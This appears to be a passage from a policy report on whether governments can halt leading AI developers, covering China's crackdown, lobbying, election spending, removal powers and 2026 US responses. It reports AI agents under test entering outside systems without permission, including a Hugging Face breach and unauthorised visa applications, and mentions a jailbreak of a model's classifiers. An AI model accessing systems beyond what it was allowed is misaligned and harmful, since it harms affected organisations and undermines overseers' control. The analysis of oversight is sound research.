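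The timing also raises doubts that data security was the main motive for acting against Didi. The CAC said Didi's violations began in 2015, but it opened its review only two days after the company listed in New York. The listing could have created a new risk if American regulators demanded sensitive records, and China soon required security reviews before such listings. Outsiders cannot judge how serious this risk was because the evidence is secret. The CAC also complained that Didi had only pretended to follow its instructions, so part of the offence was disobedience.

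CSIS concludes that Beijing was willing to accept significant costs for political control. That conclusion fits Ma's loss of control over Ant and the personal fines on Didi's executives. It fits the gaming measures less well, because the freeze also hit small studios whose founders had no political influence, and the limits on children's play addressed a real worry among parents. A wish to control powerful founders probably affected when and how severely regulators acted, but most of the measures also addressed a problem that would have worried officials in other countries.

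### Has China halted a leading AI developer?

The crackdown shows that a government can accept very large losses to stop a national champion, at least when its top leaders want to. It is much weaker evidence about regulators acting alone. Didi went ahead with its listing when the CAC only warned it, and the NPPA's 2023 draft rules lasted about a month.

Chinese regulators have often acted against AI products in 2026, but mostly minor ones. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April, the CAC removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents for offences such as failing to register a model, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September the CAC had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps in a second phase aimed at fake news, impersonation and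 content harmful to minors. Both outlets belong to the state or the Communist Party and have an interest in making the campaign look successful.

Regulators have treated the leading developers more gently. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance services had failed to label AI-generated content properly. It ordered ByteDance to correct this and penalised those responsible, but AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* mentions no order to suspend the services. Another regulator has protected a leading developer's name, publicising a 5,000-yuan fine on a company that had used DeepSeek's logo to sell unrelated software, according to National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026).

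China came closest to halting deployment at a leading developer in July, when its rules on humanlike AI took effect. The rules cover chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not workplace assistants. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the features that let people create their own AI companions, as Tencent had done in June, but the companies' main chatbots stayed online. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that users protested at losing their chat histories.

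Beijing also vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, citing controls on technology exports. As with Ant's listing, it blocked a deal but left the company's product in use.

No public order appears to have stopped a leading Chinese developer from training a model or offering its main chatbot. Regulators have taken smaller measures, but the published grounds concern content, fraud, children and technology exports, not the danger that a system might escape human control. The government has probably been lenient partly because it regards AI as a strategic technology, which features prominently in the five-year plan it published in 2026. Regulators may also need fewer formal orders because they could privately tell a company to delay a model, which would leave no public record.

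China's registration system gives regulators another quiet way to hold back a model. Developers must register a large model before offering it to the public, and Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, stayed in limited testing from March 2023 until it was approved that August. A regulator worried about a new model could leave the application unanswered, as the NPPA, the games regulator, did with new games. That would keep the model from the public, but the developer could still train it and use it internally.

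## How do lobbying, election spending and job moves raise the price of a halt?

Feng Shixin's superiors reportedly removed him from his post over China's draft gaming rules. An American company can lobby officials, pay for ads against them at the next election, or offer them better jobs, though it can't dismiss them. The threat of hostile ads and the hope of a job add to the political cost in the earlier model of an official's decision.

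Lobbying can also change the official's estimate of the danger. In the invented example, a 1-in-10 chance of disaster made a halt worth 2 to society, against a social cost of 1. If a lab's lobbyists persuaded the official that the chance was 1 in 20, the official would value the halt at only 1, no more than its social cost. Even an official with no political fears would then see no reason to order it.

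### Lobbying

Companies must report to Congress what they spend on federal lobbying. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. Adding the half-year figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings Anthropic's total for the first nine months to $5.64 million and OpenAI's to $3.75 million.

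Older technology companies have spent this much for years. Microsoft has reported spending at least $2 million on lobbying every quarter since 2021, and Google has often reported more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Meta was spending $5.1 million a quarter in 2023.

These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic earned the equivalent of its lobbying budget for the quarter about every 16 minutes. The filings also miss some of a large company's influence, because a chief executive who occasionally phones the president doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing does not show which side of a bill a company took or whether it changed anyone's decision. Better evidence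 of influence would be a company's wording in a final rule, or an official who dropped a planned order after adopting a lab's own estimate of the risk.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that spending on lobbying gives a company little protection. It outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year, yet the June directive took Anthropic's models offline. The industry also failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025.

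Lobbyists probably have more success in stopping new laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that a federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, so opponents have several chances to block or weaken it. If the labs' allies blocked the Kill Switch Act, for example, officials would still have to rely on older statutes, which would make every later halt harder even if no lobbyist opposed it.

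Companies also lobby for government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that their campaign has been as much about winning this support as about deterring regulation, PYMNTS reports. Such support gives the government a larger stake in the labs' success, much as a loan guarantee would. But some requests could make restraint easier. For example, OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which might help labs coordinate a pause.

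Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI. He adds that the companies might use their own models to sway public opinion. But he considers their influence reversible, unlike society's dependence on AI.

### How two state laws changed

Successive drafts of a law are more informative than spending totals, because we can compare the changes with what companies asked for. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to be able to shut them down completely. It also let the state attorney general sue a developer for careless safety practices before any disaster occurred.

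In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to focus the bill on penalties after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety practices in advance, and opposed creating a new state agency. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The bill still let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a dangerous activity, and it kept the shutdown requirement. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and OpenAI warned that the bill could drive companies out of California.

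Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His objections may have been sincere, since he had signed 17 other AI bills the previous month, but he clearly had the industry's importance to the state in mind. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

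New York's RAISE Act also lost its strictest parts after reaching the governor. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. It also made them responsible for ensuring that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes that version as prohibiting the release of "high-risk models", which would have worked like an automatic deployment halt.

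Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors, attacked the bill as part of a patchwork of state laws that would help China win the AI race. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Janssen (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* that the maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, to match California's law. The changes also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

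New York Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of Assembly member Alex Bores's AI bill shortly after Leading the Future began running ads against him, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The ads are unlikely to have caused this, since the group had spent only about $118,000 on them in the first week and they attacked Bores, not Hochul. New York governors often renegotiate bills before signing them, and the Trump administration's attempt to override state AI laws gave Hochul another reason to copy California's approach. Private lobbying may have mattered more, but it is much harder to trace.

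Both states enacted duties to publish and report, but not the provisions closest to a halt. In each state, the legislature had approved those stricter provisions and the governor removed or vetoed them. A company that wants to keep a state from gaining the power to order a halt may therefore need to persuade only the governor.

### Threats and rewards at elections

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its largest funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants light federal rules that override state ones. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races undecided at the time. A rival network, Public First, spent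 more than $63 million to support stricter rules, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

It is only partly right to describe Public First's committees as Anthropic's, as many reports do. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, but Anthropic (2026) states that the group may not use this money to influence any candidate's election. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's employees also fund a conventional committee, which can give directly to candidates.

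Anthropic's $40 million may still have helped Public First in elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the group looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future because many people believed Anthropic was backing it. Tax law is also usually read as requiring such a non-profit to keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar Anthropic gives for public education lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections.

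Meta concentrated on state races. It put $65 million into four committees because it worried about differing state AI rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The committees had returned $25 million by the end of August, The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

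A high success rate is poor evidence of influence, because a group can back candidates who would have won anyway. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Supporting a safe candidate may still buy access. In a 2016 field experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether those meetings changed any votes.

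Bores's campaign for Congress is the clearest example of election spending as a threat. Leading the Future chose him as its first target and spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. He warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). In June he lost the primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

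The money may not have decided the result. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that the attack drew Bores more than $19 million in support from safety-minded groups and much favourable press coverage. His chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher also had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

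The race could still frighten other politicians, who may remember only that Bores regulated AI and lost. But at $8 million per target, Leading the Future's entire midterm spending would have paid for fewer than seven such campaigns, and Congress has 535 voting members. Legislators may have more to fear where campaigns cost less. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican House primary in Montana by 30 points, faced $877,000 in ads for his opponent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), though with a margin that wide he might have lost anyway.

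If the threat works, we should see lawmakers in competitive seats abandoning AI bills more often than those in safe ones, or telling colleagues that they don't want to be the next Bores. There is little sign of this so far. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act one month after Bores's defeat, although Lieu's seat is safe. Wiener, who wrote the bill with the shutdown requirement, won a seat in Congress in November with help from Public First.

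The cryptocurrency industry has a longer record of election spending. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised it. *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*, an article on the trade site CryptoPotato, reports that Brown seemed to soften his position when he ran again in 2026, and told the New York Times that crypto had a role in the economy. The industry spent another $64 million against him, but he won. The earlier defeat may still have changed what he said about crypto.

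Political spending can also fail to secure a politician's loyalty or win an election. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that committees linked to the group put $4.8 million into the Senate campaign of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

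Election spending can also hurt the spender. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost, one of them a sitting congressman. An official could therefore face hostile ads for being too lenient with the labs as well as too strict.

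The ads seldom tell voters that the dispute is about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found AI-funded groups praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas as one of its warriors. A group that opposes halts could therefore use taxes or immigration to attack an official who ordered one, without having to defend the lab.

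Donors can spend directly on the election of California's attorney general, who would bring cases under Anthropic's proposal. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue orders under the Kill Switch Act, is appointed, so donors would have to reach the Secretary through the president. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, as much as they gave to Leading the Future.

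### Job moves

People move back and forth between government and AI labs or their investors. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Sriram Krishnan left the same firm to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano took a senior post at the institute after working in AI research, including at OpenAI.

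Political operatives change jobs too. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, used to work for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. According to Transformer, several others in the network came from the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory. These operatives cannot order a halt themselves, but they know people who work for the officials who can.

The prospect of a future job creates a clearer conflict of interest than a past job does, because the official could gain by being lenient now. An official who used to work for an AI investor may sincerely think halts are a bad idea, and that belief may have led them to the career. Kupor's former job doesn't make his warning about China any less likely to be true.

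To show that the hope of a job changes officials' decisions, researchers need to compare how officials treat their future employers with how they treat similar companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann did this for American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The patents issued as a result were of lower quality.

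Other research links moves to the private sector with tougher enforcement. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that, on the whole, those who later went into private practice had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. The study also found some evidence of leniency. In banking, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that firms hire regulators for their expertise better than the idea that firms reward them for leniency. Agarwal and colleagues reported similar findings on bank examiners.

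The difference may depend on what employers want. A law firm wants someone who knows how to fight a case, so a tough record helps. A company applying for patents gains directly from a friendly decision. An AI lab could value either toughness or friendliness. CAISI's testers might impress a lab by finding a dangerous flaw its own staff had missed, but an official who had shut down the lab's main product would probably be less welcome.

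AI also has few employers at the frontier, and they pay far more than the government. A government tester who alienates two or three labs loses much of the job market for a rare skill, so testers have an incentive to stay on good terms with the labs. A long ban on joining a lab after leaving government would weaken this incentive, but would also make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology. The FAA's dependence on Boeing's analysis shows the danger of having too few such people. A narrower rule could bar officials from working on a halt decision about any company with which they are discussing a job, and could require the agency to publish officials' later job moves so that researchers could look for a pattern.

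No published study has done this for AI regulators, and there have been too few halt decisions to compare. The list of job moves therefore shows that conflicts of interest are possible, but not that they have stopped anyone from ordering a halt.

### Do safety rules serve the largest labs?

The labs also disagree about regulation. OpenAI wants only federal rules, while Anthropic has supported stricter laws in California and New York. When it announced its second $20 million donation in July 2026, Anthropic said transparency alone was no longer enough. Its critics argue that it wants regulation to hinder competitors, and that Amodei is a hypocrite for warning about AI while building more powerful models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Amodei and the company reply that their concern about safety is sincere.

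The critics have a reasonable economic argument. Testing, audits and legal advice cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small developer's revenue. Anthropic already does much of what it asks the law to require, so a new rule would also add less to its costs than to those of a less careful rival.

But most of the proposed rules, including SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act, exempt small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta also all opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill favored the leading companies. The exemptions don't fully answer the critics, however, because a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually spend more than $100 million on training. The rules would then apply to it just as it became a serious competitor.

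Anthropic's record is mixed. It asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047, then came close to endorsing the weaker version. It now proposes letting a court suspend a model before any disaster, which is stricter than what it wanted in 2024 and would apply to its own models too. This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though it could also profit from the rule.

A training halt at every lab would favour the leaders over newcomers, while a halt at one lab would favour its rivals. Accusations of favouritism can therefore hurt officials politically. If an official halted OpenAI on evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI's supporters would say that the government was helping a competitor, and some voters would believe them. The official could answer them more convincingly if the evidence came from independent testers who had put every leading lab through the same tests.

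## Who controls the officials who would have to order a halt?

The president can fire most senior federal officials. If the president wants AI to develop faster, an official who halts a leading lab risks dismissal. That risk adds to the political cost in the earlier model.

In the invented example, a halt would have prevented a harm of 2 at a social cost of 1, and the official declined because of a political cost of 1.5. Suppose fear of dismissal accounted for 1 of that 1.5. An official whom the president could not fire would then count a political cost of only 0.5, for a total cost of 1.5, and order the halt. But protection from dismissal can also block a halt that the president wants. He can get one quickly from officials he can fire, while protected officials could refuse, for good or bad reasons.

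### The power to dismiss

Most of the federal officials who might halt an AI lab have never been protected from being fired by the president without cause. They include the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs most export controls, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue orders under the Kill Switch Act.

Congress gave more protection to members of commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

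In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these things. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf. Otherwise, he argued, voters could not fairly hold the president responsible for what those officials did.

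The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists some that the dissenting justices thought were exposed, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can force recalls.

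On the same day, the Court sided five to four with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Roberts wrote that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The same historical argument would be hard to make for a new AI agency.

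*Slaughter* therefore changes little about who could halt a lab today, but it makes an independent federal AI regulator much harder to create. The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and a halt order would do that. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority of commissioners before an agency acts. Such rules would be a poor fit for an emergency power because, as the Service warns, they might leave the agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

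The president cannot dismiss judges or state officials, so they are more promising choices for ordering a halt than federal agency officials. Anthropic's proposal for California relies on both. Congress could also set conditions under which a federal official must order a halt, as it did when it required regulators to act on failing banks. The president could still fire an official who obeyed, but would have to do so publicly and for carrying out a clear legal duty.

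The majority in *Slaughter* also made a reasonable case against independence, arguing that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress, and legislators have donors and local employers to think about. This can do harm, as in the AmTrust case, where a congressman helped delay the seizure of a bank.

Trump has been open about directing commissions. After the November midterms he announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon require the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, including an analysis of the cost to companies. The subject is trivial, but the president was announcing a decision that Congress had assigned to a commission.

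### The testing institutes

An official considering a halt needs evidence, and some of it would come from government testers. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) |
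| Original mandate | Tests for a broad range of harms, including harms to society | Tests of models and guidance on AI safety |
| New mandate | More on weapons, cyberattacks and crime; nothing on bias or free speech | Security tests, plus promotion of American standards and resistance to foreign regulation |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million in 2026 | About $10 million before and after |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Far fewer, and some have left |
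| Power to demand or stop a model | None before or after | None before or after |

The British change was mostly in emphasis. The institute kept testing models for the dangers most likely to justify a halt, such as help with weapons or hacking. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and in 2026 it measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones on cyber tasks.

The American mandate changed more. Robertson, in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, describes a shift from overall safety toward a promise to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. The institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed five focus areas for CAISI in March 2026 (NIST (2026)). Two were about security, and the other three were spreading the use of AI at home, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. Staff can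 still find a dangerous flaw in an American model, but publishing it would work against much of the rest of their job.

CAISI's budget did not shrink when it was renamed. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post from a grant-writing company, gives $10 million for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. Either figure is small for the work. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

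CAISI's more serious troubles began in 2026, long after it was renamed. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct the centre, then replaced him before he had finished joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. The centre has had no permanent director since.

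In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. His letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) does not say who gave the instruction. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The same article puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

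"Stopped" may be too strong. NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in the autumn Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with the centre. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. So the centre can still do technical work, but an assessment of a Chinese model, or a test that a private partner announces, is much easier to publish than bad news about a leading American lab.

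The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press notes that some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since Kratsios had told Congress that the centre could use more resources. But the testers would answer to the people who set the policy of rapid development, and a test result that supported a halt would be awkward for both groups.

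Obernolte's bill, which a House committee approved in June, would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre but would not stop one from choosing a compliant director. The administration has renamed the centre again, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What the government did about the 2026 incidents

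In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside systems without permission. The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face. In a milder case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk (2026). No deaths are known to have resulted, but the agents had done things their developers did not intend and did not notice in time. Officials who had previously had only forecasts now had real incidents to respond to.

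An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FTC can demand a company's records in such an investigation, but the company can keep operating in the meantime.

Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that checks them again, and a board committee that oversees the rest. 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but that it has no legal force and the companies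 can largely choose their own auditors. The Accord also has no provision for what happens if an auditor finds that a model is out of control.

The companies later accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

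Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to report. Under the charter, the force will consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of breaches and hacking incidents, but also the effects of excessive regulation, Hindustan Times reports. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks.

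In their first message to the labs, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the White House's account of the first meeting mentioned no new laws or rules. After the visa incident, Clayton said, the government told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He did not say that the government had told Anthropic to stop testing the agents or using the model.

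In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. The founding memo focuses mostly on foreign agents and criminals who misuse AI, but it also covers companies that break the law. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before seeking charges in an AI case. This may make prosecutions more consistent, but it also gives senior political appointees an early chance to object to them.

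By early December, no federal halt order had become public since the June directive against Anthropic's two models, and the Super Intelligence Force had not recommended one.

### Why not slow down?

In September, as lab executives and researchers called for a slower pace, Trump replied that only extremely negative forces talked about AI's dangers and that whoever won in AI would win overall, according to 444. He tasked the Super Intelligence Force with ensuring that "America continues to lead the World". Clayton made the same argument more carefully, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because being first would leave the country better able to deal with the other risks, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

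Clayton had also rejected a pause in a CNBC interview on 30 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he offered early aviation as a model because the government had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". But Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida raised doubts about whether one agency could do both jobs.

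### Was it reluctance?

A lack of legal power explains some of the government's restraint, but probably not most of it. Export-control law restricts foreigners' access to technology, so it suits a model on sale better than an agent that misbehaves in a company's internal test. Officials who wanted to halt such a test would have had a weak legal case, but also good reason to ask Congress for a stronger law. Clayton instead said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with the harm. The same administration had also found a legal way to take two models offline in June.

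The companies' own pauses are a better explanation. By 25 September, four days before the Accord, OpenAI had said it would stop most work with its most capable models, so an order to do the same would have achieved little at first. But a government relying on the pauses would presumably want a say in when they ended, and the Accord does not provide one. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. Clayton also argued that pausing was a bad strategy, and did not cite the companies' pauses as a reason to hold back.

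Companies that agree to slow down together also risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A binding order would largely remove that risk, because a company that obeyed it would not be making a deal with its rivals. This gives officials a reason to prefer an order to voluntary restraint, even when the labs are willing to slow down.

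That leaves political reluctance, which was open in this case. Trump said he did not want to slow AI development, and his officials acted accordingly. His motives may have been mixed, but there is no public evidence that any official wanted a halt and kept quiet for fear of being fired.

We should not expect much evidence of officials yielding to the threat of dismissal, because a president can choose officials who already agree with him. Clayton rejected a pause four days before Trump named him to lead the task force, and Kupor warned against slowing down within days of becoming its vice chair. Neither man had to be threatened to oppose a slowdown. The power to appoint may therefore matter more than the power to remove. A different ruling in *Slaughter* would have left the power to appoint intact and, by protecting commissioners' terms, only slowed their turnover.

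The incidents are also a limited test of officials' reluctance to order a halt, because the known damage was limited and the companies stopped some of the riskiest work themselves. Even an official who cared only about public harm might have declined to order a halt in October, but would probably have asked for the power to order one later.

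## Can national security be a reason to halt or seize an AI firm?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, over a flaw that had not harmed anyone. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that governments are too reluctant to stop leading AI firms. But the administration acted because it feared that foreigners would misuse the models, and in February it had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. It issued no halt order after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

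### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model called Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It did not release the model publicly because Mythos was also unusually good at exploiting such flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access promptly when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

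That release came on 9 June, in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved cyber-defenders. Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). The government had tested these safeguards in advance and, by Anthropic's account, approved the release.

Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

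On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take them down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Commerce treats giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered immigrants in California, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

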